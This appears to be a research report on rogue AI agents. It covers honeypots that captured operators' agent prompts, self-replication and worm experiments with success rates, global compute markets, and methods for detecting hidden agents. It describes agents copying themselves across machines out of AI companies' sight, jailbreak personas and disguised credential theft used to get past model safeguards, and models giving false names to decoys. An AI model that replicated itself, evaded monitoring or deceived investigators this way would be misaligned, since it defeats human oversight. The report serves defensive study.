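An agent that uses an exposed model server reveals its instructions to the server's owner. Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, showed this with decoys that looked like badly configured model servers. In March 2026, three operators tried to use the decoys for hacking tools or related work. Each request carried the agent's full context, so the researchers could read the instructions, the list of tools and any target.

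One operator sent the 140,000-character prompt described above, telling a security-testing agent called Strix never to ask for permission and aiming it at a French auction site. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering the agent. Zenity blocked the attempt. Another operator supplied about 150 hacking tools but no target. The third gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a persona designed to stop the model from refusing requests. That operator's software also leaked a GitHub account name, which the researchers traced to what was probably the operator's own profile.

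In May 2026, Sysdig, another security company, documented an attack in which an agent moved from one vulnerable program to an internal database. The agent's model ran elsewhere, so Sysdig's researchers saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On June 12, in a separate case, they observed a hacking tool that used somebody else's exposed model for its reasoning, so they could see the reasoning too.

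Human operators also built and directed the model-hijacking agent that Symantec described in October. Poireault reports that Symantec's decoy captured the agent's full instructions without running its tools, so the instructions show what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how well it would have worked. The operators had disguised credential theft as ordinary software development to get around the safety controls of commercial models.

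In January, Techzine reported a larger campaign against exposed model servers, which investigators traced to someone using the alias "Hecker". None of these cases involved a known rogue agent. Symantec's decoy alone received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, so a rogue agent looking for free inference would have some chance of hitting a decoy. But decoys are only a small share of exposed servers, and an agent that found a real one might go unnoticed for months.

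### METR's analysis of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examines whether agents could spread without human control. It considers agents that obtain a model's weights, acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, potentially equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers.

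That argument was about what future agents might do, since the models of 2024 could not reliably complete the whole process. Some developers later gave replication less prominence in their safety policies. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. Meanwhile, experiments began to provide evidence on the steps that METR had reasoned about.

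### Replication experiments in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model direct access to a second machine, and it made a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Neither test required a model to break into a machine and then copy itself there.

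Palisade's researchers combined the two in May 2026. They told each model which machine to attack, planted one simple weakness on that machine, and left out the defences a company would normally have. A run counted as a success if a copied model answered requests on the target machine. Claude and GPT couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent built to spread by itself across an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. When it took over a machine with such a processor, it installed another copy of the model. Machines without one ran only the directing program and sent their requests to an infected machine that had the model, so no AI company could see the requests or cut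 the agent off.

The October tests by Zhou and Freeman covered more ordinary hardware. GLM-5.2 had to install an 8-billion-parameter model on eight machines in an isolated Google Cloud network and get the copies to continue the process.

| Date | Model doing the work | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Copy itself to a machine it could already use | 70% of attempts |
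| May 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | Break into one named machine and copy itself | 19% (9 of 47) |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Same | 33% (16 of 48) |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Same, but copy Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, but copy Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) |
| June 2026 | An open-weight model on one processor | Spread through 33 machines in seven days | Copies on 20.4 machines on average, over 15 runs |
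| October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight machines | All eight in four of five runs, seven in the other |

The May percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Counting those refusals, it succeeded in only 7% of its runs. Refusals are weak protection with open-weight models, because anyone can retrain the models to comply.

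The success rate in Palisade's runs rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. The researchers had rented all four machines and arranged for each copy to find its next target, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly an agent would spread among strangers' servers. They thought the main obstacle would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable processors.

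The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises critics as saying that Anthropic's experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and therefore didn't show self-replication. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The objection about self-replication is fair for GLM-5.2, which spread a much smaller model than itself. But it doesn't apply to the experiments by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues, in which open-weight models carried on from copies running on the machines they had taken over.

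### From a laboratory to an uncooperative host

None of these experiments tested whether an agent could set itself up on a bulletproof host. The researchers supplied the first machine and told the agents to spread, and no agent had to earn money to pay a host. RepliBench did include tasks on obtaining resources, and in 2025 the models struggled to pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. A bulletproof host that accepts cryptocurrency and does not check customers' identities would remove that obstacle, though an agent would still need the cryptocurrency.

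Models seem to attempt replication mainly in situations that give them a reason to, though a criminal could also tell an agent to do it. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Palisade's researchers, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

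An agent could probably run on a bulletproof host today if somebody set it up. Its program needs only a cheap server, and the agent could use a small open-weight model without any AI company seeing its requests. Whether it could keep itself running there for months without human help is much less certain. It would have to replace servers that upstream providers cut off, fix its own software and keep finding money or machines, and small models are still prone to errors over long tasks. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

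That may not hold for long. In another of their tests, passing debugging notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate of installing a model from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 华尔街见闻. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at the same rate. An agent running on such a model would need only one modest graphics processor, which it could rent or steal in far more places than five H100s.

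## Cloud and compute markets beyond Western data requests

Most of the world's AI processors are in the United States or belong to American companies. About a tenth of AI computing power is in China, where Western investigators would struggle to get a cloud company's customer records. More is in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where an investigator's chances of getting records depend on which company runs the data centre. Nobody seems to have measured well how much computing power these places hold.

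Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100, so a Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest estimate by country, based mainly on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18% or so is in all other countries combined, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia and Russia.

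The method works because companies in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so trade data shows where the chips go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by chip count, which is higher than its share of computing power because many of its chips are slower. The chip count may be the better guide to where small agents could run, since a slow chip can still run a small model.

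Customs records are least reliable where people have a reason to falsify them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that the shipper had declared as electric components.

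Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's leading AI chips by assigning chip sales to buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and spending figures. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any chips they rent abroad. A significant minority of the world's chips belongs to smaller owners that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't break down.

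Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the 5% that Chinese companies own and the 10% that is in China, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world total. The true figure for China could be higher than 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from what the country's AI industry seems to need, which would be 14% of 20 million. The author admits to a lot of guessing, but a colleague's separate count of supply gave nearly the same figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

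These figures don't cover the ordinary servers that can run an agent's directing program. Those servers are more widely spread. The US has 43% of all data-centre capacity by electrical power, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*.

### Whose law applies

A chip's location and its operator's nationality can point to different governments. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for just one. Activity in Vietnam accounts for four positions, and Vietnamese companies hold one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither location nor company nationality is enough to establish government control.

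Access to customer records usually depends most on which company holds the accounts. Suppose investigators trace an agent to an American cloud company's data centre in Abu Dhabi. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand the records from the American company. But if a local partner sells the service and manages the accounts, US authorities may have to ask the United Arab Emirates government instead.

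A Chinese cloud company's data centre in Singapore is harder to classify. Singapore's police can demand data from the local subsidiary, and China's ban on giving foreign authorities data stored on the mainland doesn't cover data in Singapore. An investigator might get useful information if the subsidiary keeps its own customer records, but little if the accounts are on a system in Hangzhou that only staff in China can search.

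Exporters need a US licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* gives Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as examples of where such a company might be. The rule controls who can get chips but gives investigators no right to see a customer's records.

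| Case | Who holds the customer records | A Western investigator's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company's data centre in the Gulf | The US company, or a local partner | Good, unless the partner runs the accounts |
| Chinese cloud company's data centre in Singapore | The subsidiary, its parent, or both | Uncertain |
| Chinese company renting from a US cloud company | The US company knows its tenant, and only the tenant knows its own users | Good for the tenant's name, poor for its users |
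| Smuggled chips in mainland China | The Chinese owner | Poor |
| An individual's processor, rented out through a marketplace | The marketplace | Depends on where the marketplace is based |

The third case could be very large. The May 2026 analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. A range this wide mainly shows that outsiders don't know the amount. A US cloud company can name a Chinese tenant, but if the tenant sells access to a model, the tenant holds the records of an agent's prompts and account details. Investigators have the same problem with resellers of ordinary servers.

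### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total.

The estimate combines two approaches. For the first, Epoch AI added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news stories, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled the result up for undetected cases, assuming that authorities and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

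Epoch AI acknowledges that the detection rate is the weakest part of its estimate. Its median guess of 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor comparisons. Two cases also dominate the diversion allegations, most of which have not been proven in court. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware.

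Smuggled chips in China are beyond Western data requests, but they aren't necessarily more hidden than the country's other chips. Selling them isn't illegal within China, so an owner has no obvious reason to conceal them from the Chinese authorities or rent them out in secret. Smuggling adds to China's computing power without creating a separate, lawless market.

### China, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Russia

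China's market is by far the largest of the four for which there are figures. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that big technology companies own much of the hardware, while smaller AI developers rent from domestic cloud companies and are also building their own data centres. Its guess is that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for the first, most demanding stage of training large models. Chinese cloud companies generally have to verify a customer's identity before renting out a server on the mainland.

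The amount of hardware in China could rise quickly. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

In Southeast Asia, Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. Chinese companies have been important customers in the region because, as TechSpot explains, US rules stopped exporters from sending the best chips to China but let data centres elsewhere buy them and rent them to Chinese users. The Malaysian government knows little about who has the hardware. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asking how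 officials could enforce US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". A government willing to cooperate can therefore be unable to say who imported the chips in a data centre on its own territory, let alone who the data centre's customers are.

The Gulf's compute market is growing but is harder to measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places to build data centres, mostly because companies can get power there quickly. Chinese developers were negotiating to rent Nvidia's newest systems in the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. A breakdown of Gulf computing power by operator would show how much of it US authorities could reach through American companies, but none seems to be public.

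Russia probably has very little of the world's AI computing power, because US export controls have cut it off from advanced chips and it makes none that are comparable. Russia matters more for bulletproof hosting and ordinary servers.

### Renting from individuals

Some online marketplaces let people rent out the graphics card in a gaming PC, or a few spare machines in a small data centre. The owner installs a program that accepts jobs. The marketplace finds a renter, collects the payment and keeps a share, and the renter's software runs on the owner's machine. A card with 24 GB of memory can hold a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which takes up about 14 GB.

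The card's owner could notice constant use or unusual traffic but has little reason to look, and usually doesn't know who the renter is. The marketplace has the account and payment details. Identity checks vary, and a small rental may require only an email address and a working payment method. If the marketplace is an American or European company, investigators can ask it for records even when the card is in a country that would refuse the request. Some marketplaces use cryptocurrency and software to match owners with renters, and there may be no company that holds useful records.

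No reliable public figures seem to exist for how many processors people rent this way. Epoch AI counts the leading AI chips, so its totals probably leave out most gaming cards. These markets are probably tiny compared with the big cloud companies, but they offer hardware in the small quantities that a single agent needs.

### How much model use goes through Chinese companies

Figures on use are much scarcer than figures on hardware. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies tend to charge less, so their share of use is probably larger than their share of revenue.

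OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many models, has published one of the few direct measures. Over the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of its weekly traffic on average and nearly 30% in some weeks. Those numbers are a year old, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models to save money. The numbers also identify only the company that developed a model, not the one that ran it, which may have been American.

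Nobody can count self-hosted use accurately, because scans for Ollama servers find only those left open to the internet. Self-hosting is therefore the largest gap in these figures, and it exists in every country.

### Identifying the customer

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would have required them to collect customers' names, addresses, payment and contact details, and IP addresses, and to keep the records after an account closed. Foreign resellers of American services would have had to do the same, and the American companies would have had to drop resellers that didn't. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

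The department took comments until April 2024 and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump signed the order behind the identity checks in January 2021. President Biden signed the order behind the training reports, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Even if fully adopted, the proposal would have given the government little direct information about agents, because most agents use models that are already trained.

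The resellers' duty would have helped most in finding agents on bulletproof hosts, because an American supplier to a host like MaxiDed would at least have had to ask its foreign resellers for their customers' names. ChinaTalk also argues for identification, on export control grounds, because without it the US government can't know how China uses the computing power it rents.

There are good objections to requiring hosts to verify their customers' identities. Small hosts would have to pay for checks that a large cloud company can automate. Copies of identity documents would attract thieves, and dissidents and journalists have legitimate reasons to rent a server without giving their names. A verified name also wouldn't help if an agent had broken into a customer's server or signed up with a stolen identity.

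The displacement objection is that customers who don't want checks will go to sellers outside the rule. Someone who needs thousands of H100s has few alternatives to American companies, but an agent that needs one graphics card has many, and a rule that drove it from an American host to a bulletproof one would make it harder to see. I still expect some benefit, because sellers that skip the checks would become a smaller group for investigators to watch, but the proposal's supporters have no data on how many customers would move.

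American sellers have no general duty of this kind today. They must avoid sanctioned customers, and export rules require further checks in particular cases. Since January 2026, the US has considered exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. This applies an American identification rule in Chinese data centres, but the rule is meant to exclude banned organisations, and China's data laws could still keep the resulting records from US investigators.

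In November 2026, the Commerce Department began to regulate who uses chips in data centres abroad. According to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a data centre needs a US licence for its chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power, even through a middleman, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19.

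The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. An agent running a trillion-parameter model needs about seven H100s. The rule will make data centres ask large Chinese customers more questions, but it will have almost no effect on a customer who rents a few processors.

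EU law doesn't appear to generally require cloud companies to identify their customers either. Its cybersecurity rules require them to manage risks and report serious incidents, and the e-Evidence Regulation lets investigators demand whatever customer data a company has. China is the only one of the three with a broad identification requirement, and its records are the hardest for Western investigators to get.

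### Checking where chips are

Companies currently check where chips are mostly through paperwork and visits. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff. In May 2025, US lawmakers proposed an automatic alternative, the Chip Security Act, which would have required export-controlled chips to have some means of verifying their location. No such requirement seems to be in force.

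One way to do this is to time a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if somebody has copied the key.

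Such a check could have shown whether Megaspeed's missing processors were still in Malaysia, and it would give the Malaysian government some of the information Johari says it lacks. But it would reveal little about the customer, because it only locates the hardware. Nvidia has opposed compulsory tracking and said built-in controls would create security weaknesses, although it has developed optional software that can report a chip's location. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible tracking. Buyers who distrust the feature could buy from Huawei instead, and millions of chips already in use might never get it.

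Knowing which data centres had advanced chips would help investigators find agents mainly by letting them identify which operators to ask. They would still need an operator's cooperation to learn what was running there.

### How much of this computing power could hide an agent

The potential blind spot in China is much smaller than the country's total computing power. Companies use much of the world's AI hardware for their own purposes, such as training models, ranking advertisements and answering customers' questions, and they rent much of the rest to businesses under contract. Epoch AI can't say which of these uses is largest even for American companies, and less information is available about Chinese ones. But an owner that has spent billions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to know which customers are using them and whether they are paying.

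Even a small share of the world's chips could hide many agents. China's 10% is about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 0.1% of that is 2,000. At the speeds Zhou and Freeman's estimate implies for a small model, one H100 could serve about 35 very active agents, so 2,000 could serve about 70,000. A cloud company might not notice so little of its capacity going to unusual customers.

National totals are therefore a poor guide to the number of agents that could go unseen. A better estimate would use the number of processors in each country that a stranger can rent in small quantities, what identification sellers require, and how many of those processors are idle. No one seems to have published such a count, even for the United States.

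## What outsiders can see of an uncooperative host

A host has to stay connected to the rest of the internet to be useful. Its customers' traffic crosses other companies' networks and reaches other people's machines, and the host has to take payment somehow. Outsiders can use traces of this traffic and these payments to find a host that ignores their requests, and sometimes to work out what its customers are doing. It is much harder to tell whether a customer is an AI agent.

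### What outsiders can collect

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Does it separate an agent from an ordinary script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing announcements | Public messages between networks | Which network carries an address, through which carriers, and when that changed | No |
| Historical domain records | Saved answers to past lookups of site names | Which sites pointed to an address, and when | No |
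| Flow records | Packets crossing a carrier, usually a sample | Addresses, ports, times and volumes | Rarely, though a connection to a company that sells inference is a hint |
| Internet-wide scans | Connection attempts to every address | Which programs answer, and often their versions | Only if the agent's software accepts incoming connections |
| Decoy servers | Whatever visitors send | Commands, passwords and text | Sometimes |
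| Logs at visited sites | Requests to the site | Address, time, page, and anything the visitor posts | Sometimes |
| Payment trails | Public cryptocurrency transactions, company records | Who paid the host, and how much | No |

Routing and domain data are the easiest to get. RIPE NCC, the European address registry, runs collectors that save a copy of the internet's routing tables every eight hours, so anyone can check years later which carriers a host used. Researchers build domain records by looking up large numbers of site names at regular intervals and saving the results. But an agent without a website won't appear in domain records, and its host announces the same block of addresses whether the server is running an agent or is switched off.

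In an internet-wide scan, a researcher's computer tries to connect to every address on a chosen port and records the responses. One machine can scan all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses this way in about an hour. SentinelLABS and Censys found exposed model servers through scans like this. But scans detect only programs that wait for incoming connections. The program that directs an agent mostly makes outgoing connections, so a scan may find nothing running on its server.

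Flow records cover outgoing connections, but carriers usually compile them from a sample of packets. The hacking agent with the 140,000-character prompt would have uploaded at least 280 megabytes over its task, or about 200,000 full-sized packets. A carrier that sampled one packet in 10,000 would have recorded about 20. Those might be enough to show that the server was exchanging data with a company that sells inference, but a customer-service chatbot would leave the same record.

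Payments are even less specific. TRM Labs could trace a drug marketplace's payments to Virtualine, but a payment doesn't identify the software a customer runs.

Logs at the sites an agent visits are more promising because they record what the agent does. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Lugoloobi and colleagues used the actions and timings that a website recorded to identify which of 14 models was driving a web-browsing agent. The agents were doing harmless tasks, and the researchers already knew that each visitor was an agent, which a real site owner would have to establish first.

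### Finding the host

Outsiders have to find a bulletproof host before they can watch it. Researchers have tried three main approaches since 2009, and each became less useful as hosts changed how they obtained servers and addresses.

*FIRE* (Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues, 2009) looked for networks where abuse was concentrated. It monitored phishing sites, sites that infected visitors' computers, and servers that controlled hijacked machines. An honest company usually cleans up a hacked server fairly quickly, so FIRE gave weight to abuse that persisted. It also adjusted for the size of each network. The result was a public ranking of the worst networks. A ranking has no detection rate, so FIRE's accuracy can't be compared directly with that of later systems.

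FIRE was much better suited to hosts like McColo, which kept its customers in one network, than to resellers. When a bulletproof host rents servers from a large legitimate company, abuse by the host's customers is a small part of that company's traffic and barely affects the company's FIRE score.

ASwatch, which Konte, Perdisci and Feamster published in 2015, identified malicious networks by their routing behavior instead of the abuse they hosted. A host that ignores complaints tends to lose carriers and has to find new ones. It may also announce its addresses in small pieces, or for short periods. ASwatch learned these patterns from the routing records of known malicious and legitimate networks. In tests it detected up to 93% of the malicious networks and wrongly flagged about 5% of the legitimate ones.

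With a 5% false positive rate, ASwatch could have flagged around 2,500 honest networks among the internet's roughly 50,000 autonomous systems in 2015, probably far more than the number of bulletproof networks. It was better at listing networks for people to check than at deciding which ones to block. Resellers escaped detection because a host without its own autonomous system has no routing behaviour to analyse.

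Alrwais and colleagues responded in 2017 by examining units smaller than a network: the blocks of addresses that a provider registers as passed on to a customer. Their program combined those registrations with historical domain records to learn how malicious blocks differed from ordinary ones. In tests, it found 98% of the known malicious blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent. They used a more cautious version to find the 39,000 malicious blocks described earlier.

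Most of the servers in MaxiDed's records that Noroozian and colleagues checked had no such registration, so a program that starts from registrations would have missed them. It would also miss many leased addresses for the same reason.

None of these systems was designed to find AI agents, and they would not detect a quiet one. But abuse by the host's other customers might expose it. If spam or malware from the same address block has already put that block on a blocklist, a company that sells inference can check whether any of its own customers connect from there. This would work only for some addresses, since the lists flagged at most about one in seven of MaxiDed's in any year.

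### CyberBunker before and after the raid

In 2013, the bulletproof host CyberBunker began operating from a former NATO bunker in Germany. It offered to host anything except child sexual abuse material and terrorism-related content, and to keep its customers' servers online whatever happened. In September 2019, 600 police officers raided and seized the bunker. Prosecutors alleged that its customers included Flugsvamp, a marketplace that handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade.

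Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, used old records to find what outsiders could have noticed while the host was running. They started with three drug shops named in the indictment. Historical domain records showed that all three had pointed to the same block of IP addresses, and an archived Spamhaus blocklist led to two more blocks. The three blocks contained 2,304 addresses in total.

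The researchers first checked CyberBunker's routing for changes of carrier. CyberBunker had its own addresses, so it was the kind of host ASwatch was meant to catch, and they expected that complaints might have forced it to switch carriers. Saved routing tables from five collectors, covering June 2013 to the raid, showed that each address block kept the same carriers throughout. The researchers tested only for carrier changes and did not run ASwatch itself, but a detector that relied on those changes would have missed one of Europe's best-known bulletproof hosts for six years.

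Domain records were more informative. Weekly lookups of about 200 million names between 2016 and 2019 turned up 1,159 domains on 207 of CyberBunker's addresses, and 18 of those addresses held nearly 70% of the domains. The remaining addresses, 91% of the total, had no recorded domain, so this part of the study doesn't cover whatever was running on them.

Kopp and colleagues also found saved copies of 468 of the websites and sorted them by hand. About a third were blogs filled with automatically generated text, and another 112 were parked domains, which had no real content. Only 33 sites were about drugs. The records that were easiest to search would not have included Flugsvamp, the host's most notorious alleged customer, because dark web marketplaces don't use ordinary domain names.

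The flow records came from a large internet provider and an internet exchange, where many networks connect to each other. They covered 18.9 terabytes of traffic over six weeks in June and July 2019, before police raided the bunker. The lists of the 100 networks that exchanged the most traffic with CyberBunker had almost nothing in common between the two sources. A single cooperative carrier might therefore see only a fraction of a host's contacts.

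Both sources showed that machines in the bunker were contacting far more networks than were contacting them. Much of this traffic used SSH, a protocol for logging in to a computer remotely, which was more common than encrypted web traffic. Kopp and colleagues traced the SSH traffic to a search for vulnerable routers across the equivalent of more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses, or about 22.5 million addresses in total.

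The researchers also examined packet sizes. Web traffic normally consists of very small packets, which set up a connection, and nearly full ones, which carry the content. CyberBunker sent many web packets of 200 to 300 bytes, while two other hosting companies did not. The researchers traced these packets to about 400 network blocks, where they suspected hijacked machines were receiving instructions.

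After the raid on CyberBunker, Lalji (2021), in *Real-Time Honeypot Forensic Investigation on a German Organized Crime Network*, used a decoy to receive traffic still arriving at the host's old addresses. Some of it came from hijacked computers in several networks that were trying to reach their control servers. If AI agents had depended on a shared model at one of those addresses, their requests might have reached the decoy too.

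The flow records therefore contained strong signs of abuse at a time when routing data had none. But Kopp and colleagues knew which addresses to examine, because prosecutors and Spamhaus had already identified the host. They ended by asking whether the same patterns would identify other bulletproof hosts, a question they couldn't answer from one case.

Neither scanning nor control-server traffic is good evidence of an AI agent. Scripts have scanned the internet for decades, and servers that control hijacked machines don't need a language model. An agent might upload more than it downloads, because it sends long prompts and gets short replies, whereas a person browsing the web mostly downloads. But any business that runs a chatbot on a rented server would produce much the same pattern.

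### Recognising an agent at a decoy

A decoy server has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspicious. Most visitors are simple scripts that try common passwords. The owner can also set visitors tasks that a simple script can't do.

Reworr and Volkov's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) tried using response time to identify AI agents that attacked a decoy. In the paper's own tests, agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read a message and type a reply. But once the decoy was on the internet, most of the bots that attacked it were just as fast. Response time can help show that an attacker is a machine, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from a script.

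The same study used prompt injection, planting text that tells a language model to do something its user didn't ask for. An ordinary script ignores instructions it wasn't written to handle, so a visitor that follows the planted instruction probably contains a language model. Newer models often notice and refuse these instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues found the technique unreliable against strong models such as Claude Opus 5. An agent that spots the planted text also learns that the server is hostile.

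Their alternative is to make visitors write something to get what they want. One decoy appears to hold passwords and keys for a company's systems. Before releasing them, it requires a written record of the planned change, as a strict company might. The record must be at least 80 characters long, and the visitor can't submit the same text twice. Models phrase such records differently, so the researchers' program compares short sequences of letters in the text with samples from known models and picks the closest match.

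The decoy also prompts visitors to name the model they use, as if the connection required it. Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of the runs and at least one false name in 32%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six other models before naming itself.

The researchers combined the names the models gave with the models' writing, and identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. On a separate decoy, they tested how the directing program handled things like slow commands, and identified the right program out of four 92% of the time. When they told six of the models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the models.

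Another system, Trace, identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands that agents ran on a decoy. The test was easier because it covered only seven models and one hacking exercise.

These percentages measure how well researchers can tell one agent from another, not how often they would mistake a script or a person for an agent. That mistake matters more on the open internet, where agents are probably a small minority of visitors. Suppose a decoy gets 100,000 visitors, of whom 10 are agents. A test that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9 agents and about 100 others, so only about 8% of flagged visitors would be agents.

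A decoy that requires original writing might do much better, since few scripts could produce the text, though a person could. Measuring its error rate would require tests with ordinary attack traffic. When the writing is the only evidence, the program always chooses a model it already has samples from, so it would misidentify a new model until someone added samples.

Agents can also avoid decoys they recognise. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent called Rouxii that correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% when it did not. Decoys therefore probably reveal more about careless agents than about careful ones.

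A decoy works just as well when its visitor comes from a bulletproof host as when it comes from an American cloud company. Its owner gets the visitor's commands, text and connecting address without asking anyone for records.

### The agents on a German wiki

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how much outsiders can learn about agents. Both involved agents from OpenAI, but outsiders had to begin without the company's help.

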